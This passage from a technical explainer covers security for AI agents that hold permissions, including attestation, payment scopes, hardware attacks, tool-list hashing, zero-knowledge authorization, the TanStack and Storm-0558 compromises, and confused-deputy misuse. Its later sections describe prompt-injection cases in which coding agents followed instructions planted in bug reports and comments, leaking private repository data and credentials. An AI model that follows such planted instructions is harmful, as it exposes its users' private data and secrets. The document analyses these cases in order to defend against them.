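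When several agents share one approved machine, evidence about the machine doesn't identify which agent sent the request. Okutomi therefore requires the service to compare the agent's identity and the task's identity separately, even after the evidence has passed.

### What a measurement covers

A measurement identifies the code the machine loaded at the start. Much of what determines an agent's behaviour arrives later or runs somewhere else.

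| Event | Does the measurement change? |
|---|---|
| Malware replaces the runtime's program before it starts | Yes |
| The shop installs a legitimate update | Yes, so the verifier needs a new approved value |
| A developer edits the agent's standing instructions | Only if they are part of the measured files |
| An attacker exploits a flaw in the approved runtime while it runs | No |
| A complaint contains a planted instruction | No |
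| The agent connects to a new tool on another server | No |
| The company that hosts the language model changes it | No |
| The supervisor approves a refund for a fraudulent complaint | No |

Of the issues in the table, updates cause the most daily trouble. An agent's runtime may change every week, and each release fails the check until the verifier has its hash. An operator under pressure may approve any version the developer has signed, which is more convenient but also admits old versions with known flaws.

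Someone also has to check that the approved hash belongs to good code. If nobody outside the developer's company has reviewed the program, a matching measurement proves only that the shop is running what the developer shipped.

### An attested payment, step by step

*Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents* (Hawkins, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from August, applies this model to payments. Hawkins objects that existing payment schemes establish who consented or who holds a key, but not whether the program spending the money is the one somebody reviewed.

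The permission, which Hawkins calls an authorization scope, therefore includes the expected hash of the software alongside the usual limits. If the shop used this design for refunds, the payments service would make nine checks before paying:

1. The evidence is valid and contains a nonce that the payments service chose for this payment.
2. The key in the evidence has the hash that the scope specifies.
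3. The protected environment created the key, and nobody has ever been able to export it.
4. The measured software matches the version in the scope.
5. The key signed the terms of the payment, including the amount, the payee, a unique payment number and the hash of exactly one scope.
6. The payment is within the scope's limits, including the running total.
7. The scope has not expired.
8. A public log has a record of the scope, and its issuer may spend from this account.
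9. The log contains no later statement that replaces or withdraws the scope.

The earlier procedure for the refund lacked the first four checks. Check 5 also protects the amount in transit, which DPoP does not.

A scope with a limit on total spending must name the one company that keeps count. If three payment companies each applied a €100 limit only to their own payments, the agent could spend €300 while all three followed the rules. The draft also requires the company to keep a list of the payments it has counted and show it to an auditor on request. Hawkins concedes that a payment the company never listed leaves no gap in that list, so an auditor would need the bank's records to find it.

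If the payments service can't complete one of the first eight checks, it must refuse the payment. It must also report whether the payment failed a check or the service couldn't complete one. Otherwise staff can't tell an outage from a decision to refuse, and they will want to switch off checks that produce refusals they can't explain. If the service can't complete the ninth check, the issuer may have chosen in advance to let the payment wait, or to let it through until the scope expires.

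The design requires the measured program to control every use of the key, but the evidence can't establish that it does. If the program signs whatever another program on the machine sends it, all nine checks pass even though the reviewed code didn't determine what was signed. Hawkins asks that the issuer assert at registration that no such opening exists, so the payments service again relies on the issuer's word.

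Hawkins cites a study of payments by agents over 280 days that classed 21% as fictitious and 64% as transfers within a group of linked accounts. A valid key therefore proves little, but attestation would not have prevented most of these payments either, because an operator can use approved software to pay itself.

According to the draft, "no deployed system consults an attestation before releasing funds". Hawkins offers no survey to support this, and it is unconfirmed whether the statement still held in December 2026. Some systems that handle money already rely on remote attestation. Hawkins runs a payment service whose key was created inside an Intel trusted execution environment, and an open verifier checks that environment before the service counts as attested. This protects the service's customers but doesn't check the agent that pays. The narrower claim that no payment company demands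 evidence about the paying agent's software before each payment is plausible. Hawkins's systems predate the draft and don't implement it.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

All of this evidence depends on the security of the hardware that signs it. Anyone who extracts an attestation key can sign evidence for software that isn't running, and the verifier can't detect the forgery.

In 2025, two research teams published three attacks that let people with physical access to a server break trusted execution environments cheaply. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the equipment for WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000. Each attack uses a small device between the processor and its memory.

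| Attack | Access needed | What it yields | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access to an older Intel server | Protected data, which can include attestation keys | Intel: outside the protection it offers |
| Battering RAM | Brief physical access to an Intel or AMD server, and a device costing under €50 | Access to protected memory, which can include Intel attestation keys | Intel: out of scope, though a setting on newer chips helps. AMD: no fix planned |
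| TEE.fail | Physical access to a current Intel or AMD server, and under $1,000 of equipment | Attestation keys from a fully updated Intel machine, and signing keys from a protected AMD one | Both: out of scope |

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, took an attestation key from an Intel machine with all current security updates. They could then sign false evidence for software that ran without any protection. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, which is the same relay problem applied to graphics processors for AI work. The systems they broke included BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum ecosystem that handles millions of dollars a month.

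Intel and AMD do not consider such attacks their responsibility. Intel (2025) did not plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM as official vulnerabilities, because it never claimed that its memory encryption fully protects against people with physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation for TEE.fail either, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which credits members of the Battering RAM team, takes the same position.

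This fits what the makers had published, but many customers buy the technology so they don't have to trust the company that runs the server. Researchers at KU Leuven, who helped develop Battering RAM, point out that maintenance staff or a government could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said it can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. Some operators now check where a machine is, or accept only processors known to be in secure data centres. Intel likewise suggests that owners prove which machines they control. These checks make the attacks harder, but they require the service to trust the data centre again.

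Several attacks disclosed in 2026 need no physical access. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that someone who controls the host's software can read and change the memory of virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, and can forge their attestation reports. The attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. The StackWarp attack, which CISPA made public in January (*StackWarp*, 2026), affects five generations of AMD processors and undermines the integrity of protected virtual machines without reading their memory in plain text.

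*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that a machine with outdated firmware can pass for an updated one on EPYC Milan, the first AMD processors with SEV-SNP. This undermines the usual response to a software flaw, which is to install new firmware and have the verifier reject the old version. AMD ties the key that signs the evidence to the firmware version, which is meant to prevent such impersonation. But the researchers ran their own code in outdated firmware and extracted the secret seed from which the processor derives these keys. Verifiers that rely on the firmware version should therefore stop accepting Milan, at least for valuable actions.

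In September, researchers disclosed DDRop, an attack that affects both Intel and AMD. It requires control of the server's software and brief access to the machine, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

The risk from these attacks depends on who has a reason to use them. The shop has no motive to forge evidence about its own runtime, and a technician at its cloud provider would gain little from a refund capped at €100. For the shop, attestation remains a good defence against ordinary malware. A supplier that takes orders from strangers' agents has less reason to trust the evidence, because it knows little about the agent's operator, who may own the server, keep it at home and profit from the forgery.

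### Signing the agent's list of tools

An agent that finds a new tool through MCP runs the same program as before, so its measurement does not change. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, calls this silent capability escalation and proposes putting a hash of the agent's complete tool list into its certificate.

For each tool *i*, the list contains an identifier *sᵢ*, a version *vᵢ*, a hash of the code *hᵢ* and the tool's permissions *Pᵢ*. The issuer computes

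*M* = *H*((*s*₁, *v*₁, *h*₁, *P*₁), …, (*sₖ*, *vₖ*, *hₖ*, *Pₖ*))

and signs it. On each request, the verifier hashes the agent's current list and refuses access if the result differs from *M*. If the support agent acquires a web browser, its certificate stops working until a person or organisation approves the new list. The complaints and instructions the agent reads do not affect *M*, so the method doesn't detect prompt injection.

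Zhou's basic prototype verifies a certificate in 97 microseconds. A version that can hide parts of the list and prove facts about the model without revealing them takes 13.8 milliseconds. In tests with 5 to 20 agents, the whole system added less than 0.02% to the running time, which is easy to achieve when the agents spend most of that time waiting for language models. The system detected seven staged attacks as they happened, with no false alarms. Zhou devised these attacks along with the defence, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle attackers who study it first.

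The method has two weak points. For closed-source tools, Zhou hashes only the public description, such as the name, version and interface. The owner can change what the tool does without changing that description, so *M* stays the same. The verifier also needs an accurate copy of the current list. A compromised runtime could submit the old list while using the new browser, unless measured code compiles the list or every tool call passes through a gateway that enforces it. Tool manifests therefore work best alongside remote attestation.

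Zhou also proposes a way to check which language model an agent used without special hardware. A verifier repeats some of the agent's recorded requests on the declared model and compares the answers. After *n* passed checks, the share of answers that could still come from something else is at most

*ε* = 1 − *α*^(1/*n*)

where *α* is the accepted risk of error. With *α* = 5%, ten checks leave up to 26% and a hundred leave up to 3%. A substitute model that misbehaves only on rare, valuable requests could easily pass. The comparison also assumes that a model gives nearly the same answer twice, and Zhou found that nine models differed by a factor of 5.8 in how consistently they did so.

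### Proving that a request meets a private policy

The shop may have refund rules that it doesn't want to show the payments company, such as a lower limit for customers with a high fraud score. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that secret values satisfy a known rule without revealing the values.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, built a prototype for agents. The agent publishes an identifier *id*, a hash *h* of its planned actions, a nonce and a time. It keeps its secret key *sk*, a random number *ρ*, its private attributes *a* and the plan itself to itself. The proof is meant to establish that

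Poseidon(*sk*, *ρ*) = *id*

SHA-256(*plan*) = *h*

*Policy*(*a*, *plan*) = 1

Poseidon is a hash function designed to require little computation inside such proofs. The conditions tie the proof to one agent and one plan and require the plan to satisfy the policy. A gateway verifies the proof and rejects any nonce it has already received.

| Measurement on a desktop computer | Average of 20 runs |
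|---|---|
| Preparing the secret inputs | 62 ms |
| Creating the proof | 352 ms |
| Verifying the proof | 309 ms |
| Size of the proof | 805 bytes |

The total of about 0.7 seconds is acceptable for a refund. The times include starting the software for each step, so a gateway that keeps it running should be faster. More complicated policies would take longer to prove.

The prototype probably proves less than the three conditions suggest. Its circuit, the set of equations that the proof covers, has 531 constraints, but computing SHA-256 in a circuit normally takes tens of thousands. So the prototype seems to calculate the plan's hash outside the proof, in which case the proof doesn't show that the plan that passed the policy is the one whose hash was published. Fixing this would make proving considerably slower.

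The conditions also don't require anyone to have signed the private attributes. An agent that controls its own inputs could claim a low fraud score and produce a valid proof. To prevent this in the refund case, the shop would have to sign the score, and the proof would have to include a check of that signature.

The proof system also needs a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret values from it could forge proofs. A large quantum computer could break the system, and no independent party has audited the circuit. Each policy change requires a new circuit.

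Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that a valid proof doesn't show what happens next. A gateway may approve a plan to refund €80, and the runtime may then send €800 somewhere else. The payments service can prevent this by comparing the hash with the refund it is about to make. If the runtime carries out the action itself, someone needs evidence about the runtime after all, and so has to trust the hardware described above.

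Neither method checks whether the refund was a good idea. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, want several independent evaluators to judge whether an action is a good idea before the agent receives any authority. The system records the proposed action, the relevant circumstances, the applicable policies, the risk and the widest permission it could grant. He and Yu call this record a justification proof, though it is a structured case for the action and not a mathematical proof. If an agent wants to shut down a server, one evaluator might check the written policy, another might check whether other systems depend on the server, and a person might review the most dangerous cases. If the action is approved, the agent receives a temporary credential for that action only.

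He and Yu assume that nobody has compromised the evaluators or the system that issues the credential. The evaluators also need independent sources of information. If they all read the same forged complaint about order 4711, they may all approve the refund.

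## When the runtime or its signing key is compromised

He and Yu's safeguards, like most of the others, depend on a sound runtime and issuer. On 11 May 2026, an attacker got hostile code into a runtime that a major service trusted. In about six minutes, the code published 84 malicious versions of 42 software packages, all with valid attestations.

### The TanStack compromise

The runtime was a software build system, not an AI agent. It followed a fixed script to test, package and publish code for TanStack, an open-source project that makes tools for web developers. The packages were published on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. The malicious code change had the author name "claude", but TanStack's *Postmortem* identifies this as a made-up identity with no connection to Anthropic's model.

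The parties still correspond closely to those in the refund example:

| Role | TanStack's build | The refund |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | TanStack's maintainers | The supervisor |
| Runtime | The GitHub machine that runs the release process | The shop's support runtime |
| Issuer | GitHub's identity service | The shop's authorization server |
| Service | npm | The payments service |

For each run, GitHub gave the release process a short-lived identity token that npm accepted as permission to publish, so the process had no stored npm password. Each package also came with a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which build system produced it and from which source code. This attestation only describes the package's origin, much as remote attestation describes a machine, and grants no permission.

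The attack began when an outsider proposed a code change. An automatic test ran the proposed code with access to storage that the release process also used, and the code left altered files there. The outsider then emptied and closed the proposal. Nearly eight hours later, the maintainers accepted two unrelated changes, and each started the release process. The process loaded the altered files, and the hostile code in them took the identity token and published directly to npm.

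The attacker did not need an npm password. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in a database of security flaws, confirms that the attacker did not modify the release process. The token's short lifetime did not prevent the attack, because the hostile code used the token immediately and got a new one in the second run.

Installing an affected version ran a program that stole cloud, GitHub and server credentials and tried to publish itself in other packages the victim maintained. It eventually reached more than 170 packages. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that attackers got into the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

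TanStack learned of the attack from an outside researcher. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* reports detection roughly 20 minutes after publication. TanStack's timeline puts the researcher's report at about 19:50 UTC, half an hour after the first malicious version appeared and 24 minutes after the last. Removing the packages took hours longer, because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on.

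### Accurate records of a compromised build

The packages' attestations had valid signatures, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build Level 2 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a project that defines security levels for build systems. Several reports had described the attestations as Level 3, which SLSA corrected in its analysis of the attack.

| | Build Level 2 | Build Level 3 |
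|---|---|---|
| A hosted platform runs the build and authenticates the provenance | Required | Required |
| One build cannot alter files that another will load | Not required | Required |
| A build cannot reach the platform's signing secrets | Not required | Required |
| Whom the package's users must trust | Every developer who can influence the build | The platform |

The correction follows from SLSA's published requirements, though SLSA has an interest in defending its highest build level. Level 3 prohibits one build from planting files in another's cache, which is what the attacker did. A platform that kept caches separate and signing identities out of reach would have blocked this route.

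The attestations correctly identified GitHub's build machine, TanStack's repository and its release process, so a user who accepted packages only from the expected builder would have accepted the malicious ones. Level 2 does stop an impostor who publishes a similar package from somewhere else, since the impostor can't get provenance from TanStack's repository.

Level 3 doesn't check whether the source code is malicious, and an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted build can still get conforming provenance. On GitHub, developers reach Level 3 by using a shared build process instead of writing their own, which means trusting whoever controls that process.

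One warning sign was that the packages came from failed runs, which should not publish anything. The hostile code had broken the tests, so both runs failed and the release process skipped its own publishing step. According to TanStack's timeline, the first run ended eight seconds after its packages appeared on npm and about five and a half minutes before the second set appeared. An automatic alarm that also blocked publishing could have prevented the second set. But it would have missed an attacker whose code left the tests intact, and TanStack concedes that such code could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

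### What carries over to agents

An agent's runtime gets short-lived credentials because of where it runs, so hostile code running there may be able to use them. Unit 42's finding on Vertex AI showed how little can separate the runtime from such code. Agents also share storage between tasks, so an agent that reads strangers' complaints might leave behind notes, files or installed programs that a more powerful agent loads later.

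TanStack's release process also had standing permission to publish. Once the maintainers had linked it to npm, any code in the process could publish, and nobody reviewed individual publications. Similarly, any code in a support runtime with a permanent `refunds:write` permission could issue refunds without anyone reviewing each one.

The refund attestation is much narrower than TanStack's token, which was enough to publish 42 packages. Hostile code that took over the support runtime at 10:02 could use the attestation to obtain at most €100, on one order. The code could do more damage by asking the issuer for further permissions.

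In other respects, agents are harder to protect than builds. Another party can often rebuild a package from the same source and compare the results, but a language model's decision to pay a refund has no single correct output to compare. The malicious packages were also public, so strangers could inspect and report them, whereas usually only the shop, the payments company and the customer see a refund.

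### The theft of an issuer's key

The hostile code in TanStack's build had to use the identity it found there, but someone who steals an issuer's signing key can sign attestations granting any permission, without compromising a runtime.

In May and June 2023, a group that investigators link to China read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and outside experts, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group had forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016.

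Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced keys of this type by hand, and stopped replacing them in 2021 after a replacement was linked to a major outage. No automatic alert warned staff that an old key was still active.

The key was also meant only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had published its consumer and business keys in one combined list without properly updating the software that distinguished between them, so the email service for organisations accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. With the key and this flaw, the group could open essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's online email service.

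The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the forgery on 15 June, after noticing unusual access to its mail. The next day, an alert the department had written pointed to the same problem. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, so other victims couldn't have run the same check. The group downloaded about 60,000 of the department's emails during the intrusion.

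Microsoft revoked the key, corrected the check, replaced other signing keys and improved its monitoring. It investigated 46 theories of how the group had obtained the key, and by March 2024 it still didn't know.

The Cyber Safety Review Board also recommended changes for all cloud companies, and at least one large provider had already made each change. Google, for example, records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, and checks the database when someone presents one. A forger who has only the signing key can't add an entry, so Google rejects the forged token.

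The Board considers this method impossible for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins, but introspection can give them a similar check. If the payments service queries the shop's server about a forged attestation, the server should find no record of its `jti`. This works only if the server looks up the identifier, because the forged attestation would pass a signature check. A status list is much weaker here, because a forger can point to any position marked valid.

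Key-bound tokens, which the Board also recommends, stop thieves from reusing genuine tokens but don't prevent forgery with the issuer's key, because the forger can put the hash of their own public key in `cnf`.

### What an attacker can falsely attest

The consequences for the refund depend on which part the attacker controls:

| The attacker controls | What the attacker can falsely attest | For how long | What the payments service can still notice |
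|---|---|---|---|
| The agent only | No new permission, though the agent can misuse the one it has or mislead the issuer to get another | Until the permission ends, here at 10:05 plus the clock allowance | Requests outside the permission or against the service's own policy |
| The agent's host, but not the runtime's keys | What the agent saw and did. API keys and bearer tokens on the machine also work elsewhere | While the attacker has access, and until someone revokes the stolen credentials or they expire | Stolen credentials in use from an unfamiliar place |
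| The runtime | That the agent made a request, and that the supervisor agreed if the issuer relies on the runtime's report | Until the approval ends, 18:00 for a day's backlog, or the issuer refuses renewal | Unusual patterns, exceeded totals and sometimes failed hardware evidence |
| The issuer's key | Any permission from the shop, for any agent and supervisor, with any dates | Until the service stops accepting the key | Permissions beyond the issuer's limits, or missing from the issuer's records |
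| The supervisor's device | The supervisor's approval, including a signed mandate | Until someone revokes the supervisor's key | Odd times and amounts, or a missing second approval |

The times are minimums, because an attacker can use one compromised component to reach another. A compromised host may hold an administrator's password for the authorization server. An attacker who extracts the processor's attestation key, as in the hardware attacks above, can also forge the evidence about the runtime.

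### Keys that the workload cannot reach

When keys are kept separate from the program that uses them, an attack on that program falls under one of the rows above the runtime row in the table. Hostile code can then request signatures but can't take the key, so its access ends when someone removes the code. The signing program can also refuse requests that don't fit the task. If TanStack had allowed only its publishing step to obtain the identity token, the hostile code could not have used it during the failed tests.

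GitHub has since closed the shared-storage route for jobs that an outsider can start. These jobs can now read the main shared cache but not write to it, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). Jobs that only trusted people can start keep write access, so hostile code that arrives inside another project's package may still spread this way.

An issuer can keep its signing key in a dedicated security device, but an attacker who controls the issuer's server can still use the device to sign permissions. The device also doesn't protect against a compromised phone, which can sign a valid approval with a key that never leaves the phone.

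### A second signature from an independent party

In May 2026, npm introduced staged publishing. When a project turns it on, npm holds each new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, so the credentials in a build system are no longer enough to publish. GitHub, which runs npm, says this cuts the path from a compromised build to the distribution of malware.

With staged publishing, all 84 TanStack versions would have waited for a maintainer's approval. Two failed runs should have made that maintainer suspicious. But both runs followed genuine code changes, so the maintainer might have expected a release and approved a malicious version that had passed its tests.

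For refunds above €50, the payments service could require both the shop's attestation and a signature from the supervisor's phone. An attacker with only the shop's key couldn't get these refunds approved, as long as the payments service verifies the supervisor's signature itself and didn't get the supervisor's public key from the shop's compromised server. If the attacker has the phone instead, the shop's server can still refuse to issue the attestation.

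The second party also needs its own information. A supervisor who sees only the compromised runtime's description of a refund may approve it on false grounds. SLSA suggests a stricter check for software, in which an independent party rebuilds the package on its own machines. The closest equivalent for a refund is a separate program that looks up the order and payment in the shop's records. It can confirm that the customer paid and hasn't already been refunded, but not that the complaint is true.

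### Limits for each issuer

The payments service has to keep an issuer's limits in its own records, because a forger with the issuer's key can write any limit into the attestation. The shop's list entry already restricts it to one merchant, to refunds and to five-minute permissions. Adding a cap on the total refunds in any 24 hours would also limit the money at risk. If the cap is *L* and the payments service distrusts the key *t* days after the first forgery, the loss is at most

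*L* × ⌈*t*⌉

where ⌈*t*⌉ is *t* rounded up to a whole day. With a cap of €3,000, a theft that the shop discovers after six hours costs up to €3,000. If the shop takes six weeks, which is the least time Storm-0558 had access to some of the mailboxes, the cost rises to €126,000. Hawkins also measures limits over a rolling period, because a calendar day depends on the time zone. A calendar limit would also let a thief spend the full amount just before midnight and again just after.

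A thief can use up the cap and block the shop's real refunds, so the service should alert the shop well before total refunds reach the cap. The cap also limits an attacker who controls the runtime or the supervisor's phone, since the attacker's refunds count towards the same total.

The issuer can limit the damage from a stolen key by using more keys. If one company runs the authorization servers of 500 shops with a single key, a thief who steals it can forge permissions for all 500. Giving each shop its own key limits the damage from one stolen key to one shop, as long as the payments service checks which key belongs to which shop. Microsoft had separate keys for consumers and organisations, but lost the benefit because its email service didn't make that check.

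### Transparency logs and receipts

A transparency log makes it harder to use a stolen key in secret. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, define a general form of such logs, known as SCITT. The IETF published it as a proposed standard in June 2026. It is written for software, but Hawkins applies it to agents' payments. For a supervisor's day-long permission, it would work like this:

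1. The shop signs the permission and sends it to a transparency service.
2. The transparency service checks the signature and its own admission rules, then adds the permission to a log. Entries stay in order, and auditors can detect any change or deletion.
3. It returns a receipt, a signed proof that the log contains this entry.
4. The runtime sends the permission and the receipt to the payments service, which can verify both offline.
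5. The shop reads the log regularly and looks for permissions it didn't issue.

A receipt stays small even when the log is large. One common type of log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single root hash remains. Suppose a log has eight entries with hashes *h*₀ to *h*₇. To prove that the last one is included, the receipt needs only *h*₆, the combined hash of entries 4 and 5, and the combined hash of entries 0 to 3. The payments service computes

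*root* = *H*(*h*₀₋₃, *H*(*h*₄₋₅, *H*(*h*₆, *h*₇)))

and checks the transparency service's signature on the root. Eight entries need three hashes, and a million need 20, or 640 bytes.

If someone steals the shop's key and forges a permission without registering it, a payments service that requires receipts will refuse it. If the thief registers it, the service will accept it, but the forgery will stay in the log under the shop's name, where the shop can find it. Registration proves only that the issuer's key signed the statement. Birkholz and colleagues say that transparency holds a compromised issuer accountable but doesn't prevent the fraud.

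A log offers much less protection against a compromised runtime or phone, because the issuer itself signs the resulting permission. A log would have accepted the 84 TanStack attestations for the same reason.

The log's operator might be dishonest too, and show the shop a version without the forged entries. Hawkins therefore wants independent witnesses to countersign the state of the log, so that people can detect conflicting versions by comparing them. When a payment company asks whether a newer statement has replaced a permission, Hawkins also requires a signed answer that gives its position in the log. An empty reply counts as no answer, because otherwise an attacker could hide a withdrawal by blocking the reply.

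Logging every five-minute attestation is probably excessive. Day-long permissions, mandates and issuer key changes are better candidates for logging. A shop can log hashes to keep the details private, but the number and timing of the entries still show how busy its agents are.

### Monitoring by someone outside

TanStack and Microsoft both learned from outsiders that they had been attacked. The payments service can give the shop a similar outside check by reporting every refund through a channel that neither the runtime nor the authorization server can alter. The shop's accounting system then compares these reports with the shop's complaints. A refund suggests a compromise if it has no matching complaint or was made under an attestation that the authorization server never issued.

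An issuer can also hide a distinctive feature in its genuine tokens, such as a value that only its own software can compute. A forger who has the key but not that software will probably omit the feature, and the issuer's other systems can raise an alarm when it is missing. The Board recommends this only as an early warning, because a careful attacker may notice the feature and copy it.

An alarm is useful only if someone investigates it. The State Department's alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June 2023 could have passed for normal, but the department's staff investigated anyway.

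Monitoring is most useful when the warning comes before the harm. GitHub's update tool now waits at least three days before it proposes a new release, so that researchers have time to find malware in it. Security fixes are exempt. The payments service could similarly hold unusually large refunds for a day, though this would annoy some honest customers.

### Distrusting an issuer

If the shop's key is stolen, the payments service has to stop accepting it quickly and without losing track of legitimate refunds. The SCITT architecture leaves the method of revoking a stolen key to others, so the two companies need their own plan:

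1. **Agree on who can raise the alarm and how.** Some of Storm-0558's victims took Microsoft's warnings for spam. The shop and the payments company should exchange phone numbers in advance, and the payments company should be able to suspend the shop's key on its own suspicion.
2. **Remove the key at the service.** Deleting the key from the shop's website isn't enough, because the payments service has stored copies. Staff need a switch that blocks the key on every machine and clears the copies.
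3. **End everything that came from the key.** In the ID-JAG example above, a five-minute grant led to an access token that lasted a day. The payments company's own server signed that token, so it survives the removal of the shop's key. The service has to find and revoke such tokens separately.
4. **Hold the shop's refunds.** Agents should get an error message that distinguishes a suspended issuer from a refused refund, or they may keep retrying. Staff can approve urgent refunds by phone.
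5. **Work out what the thief signed.** The companies compare the refunds with the shop's records, back to the earliest possible theft. The Board recommends keeping the access logs for a key throughout its use and for at least two years afterwards. Receipts also help here, because an entry that the log recorded before the theft is still good evidence.
6. **Start again from a clean machine.** The shop needs to know how the thief got the key, or the next one may go the same way. Microsoft never found out, so it moved the creation of new keys to systems it considered safer.

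The companies should rehearse the plan, including the return to normal service. A practice run can reveal a machine that still accepts the old key or an agent that can't get a new token. Regular key changes test many of the same steps, and the Board suggests making them automatic and frequent, for example monthly. Microsoft stopped its routine key changes in 2021 after one caused an outage, and the 2016 key still worked when Storm-0558 used it.

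## When an agent misuses a permission it really has

Suppose nobody has stolen a key, but the customer who complained about order 4711 is lying and the goods arrived in perfect condition. The support agent reads the complaint and requests an €80 refund. All ten of the payments service's checks pass because the supervisor did allow a refund of up to €100 on this order, so the shop loses €80.

A narrower permission can prevent many misuses of real authority, but it would not have prevented this one.

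### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of a program misusing its authority. Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, had a compiler that its customers could run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it the right to write files there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler write to it, and the billing records were lost.

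The compiler's right to write came from Tymshare and the file name came from the customer, but nothing checked whether that right was meant for that file. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. The code was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra right.

An agent steered by text it reads is also a confused deputy. Its permission comes from the principal, but a web page, a complaint or a code comment can supply the target. Tymshare first tried making programs state which of their authorities they were using for each file. This would not work well for an agent, because the text that misleads the model can also influence which authority it chooses.

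Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and carries the right to use it, so a customer can direct the compiler only to files that the customer may already write. The refund attestation works a little like a capability because it ties the right to refund to order 4711, so a planted instruction can't redirect the money to order 4712.

### Two attacks on coding agents

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on an agent that used GitHub's MCP server to work in a developer's account. The researchers set up public and private repositories for the demonstration and planted instructions for agents in a bug report on the public one, where anyone could post. When the user asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open reports, it followed the planted instructions. It read the user's private repositories and put details from them,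 including the user's salary and plans to move abroad, in a proposed change to the public one.

The agent's token covered every repository the user could reach, so GitHub allowed every step. If the token had only allowed the agent to read bug reports in the one public repository, GitHub would have refused its first request for a private file. Invariant Labs recommends a similar limit of one repository per session, enforced by software it sells.

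In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a blog post about the finding, Willison attributes the danger to a combination of private data, hostile instructions and a way to send data out. The user's task required the agent to read strangers' text, so a safer permission has to remove either its access to private data or its ability to send data out. But an agent asked to post a summary of a private project on a public page needs both, and the same permission would cover a leak. In August 2025, GitHub began scanning for passwords and keys in what agents send to and read from public repositories (GitHub, 2025). Such a scan can catch a leaked key, but probably not other private information such as a salary.

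SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes attacks called "Comment and Control", in which the security engineer Aonan Guan and two Johns Hopkins researchers hijacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub with text in titles and comments. The agents found credentials in their own environment and published them through GitHub. The researchers could make Anthropic's agent, which reviews code for security flaws, report the credentials as one of its findings.

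An attestation that let this agent read one proposed change and post one review would not have prevented the leak, because posting a review was its job and no service checks what a program reads in its own environment. The credentials should have been kept where the agent could not read them. Ganesan expects that doing so would have blocked this attack, and that a mandate limited to named repositories would have contained the attack on GitHub's MCP server.

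| Change to the permission | Would it have stopped the GitHub MCP leak? | Would it have stopped "Comment and Control"? | Would it stop the €80 refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute expiry | No, the agent acts at once | No, but a stolen credential that expires is worth less | No |
| Key binding | No, the right runtime sends the requests | It makes stolen tokens useless if the key is elsewhere | No |
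| Only the repository or order in the task | Yes | No | No, the refund is on that order |
| Read access only | Yes, on GitHub itself | No, a leak through the log remains possible | Yes, along with every honest refund |
| Credentials out of the agent's reach | No | Yes | No |

The companies' fixes were more limited. Anthropic disabled one tool and Google added warnings to the model's instructions, while GitHub called the problem a known limitation of its architecture. Guan objects that Anthropic's and Google's agents still have overly broad tools. All three companies paid bounties, but none published a security advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

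In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) measured how much it helps to narrow an agent's permissions. Five small language models worked on 128 tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and read planted instructions along the way. Hagverdiyev recorded each request once and submitted it unchanged under four kinds of authorization. The service carried out harmful requests in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases, depending on the model, when the token was broad, and in none when the token was limited to the task's actions and resources. Adding DPoP or a separate policy program to the narrow token made no further difference.

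Hagverdiyev supplied the correct permissions by hand and counted a request as harmful only if it fell outside them, so a result of zero shows that the service enforced its limits. The wrongful refund would not count as harmful under this definition.

### What the shop can still do about the refund

The supervisor could lower the limit to €20, which would reduce the loss but also block legitimate refunds above that amount. The shop could also require a signed confirmation from the parcel company that the goods came back, which the payments service can check like any other signature. This would stop customers from getting a refund while keeping the goods, unless they sent back an empty box. Conditions like this replace the agent's judgement with a fact that someone else vouches for, but the shop uses an agent partly to handle complaints that no such fact can settle.

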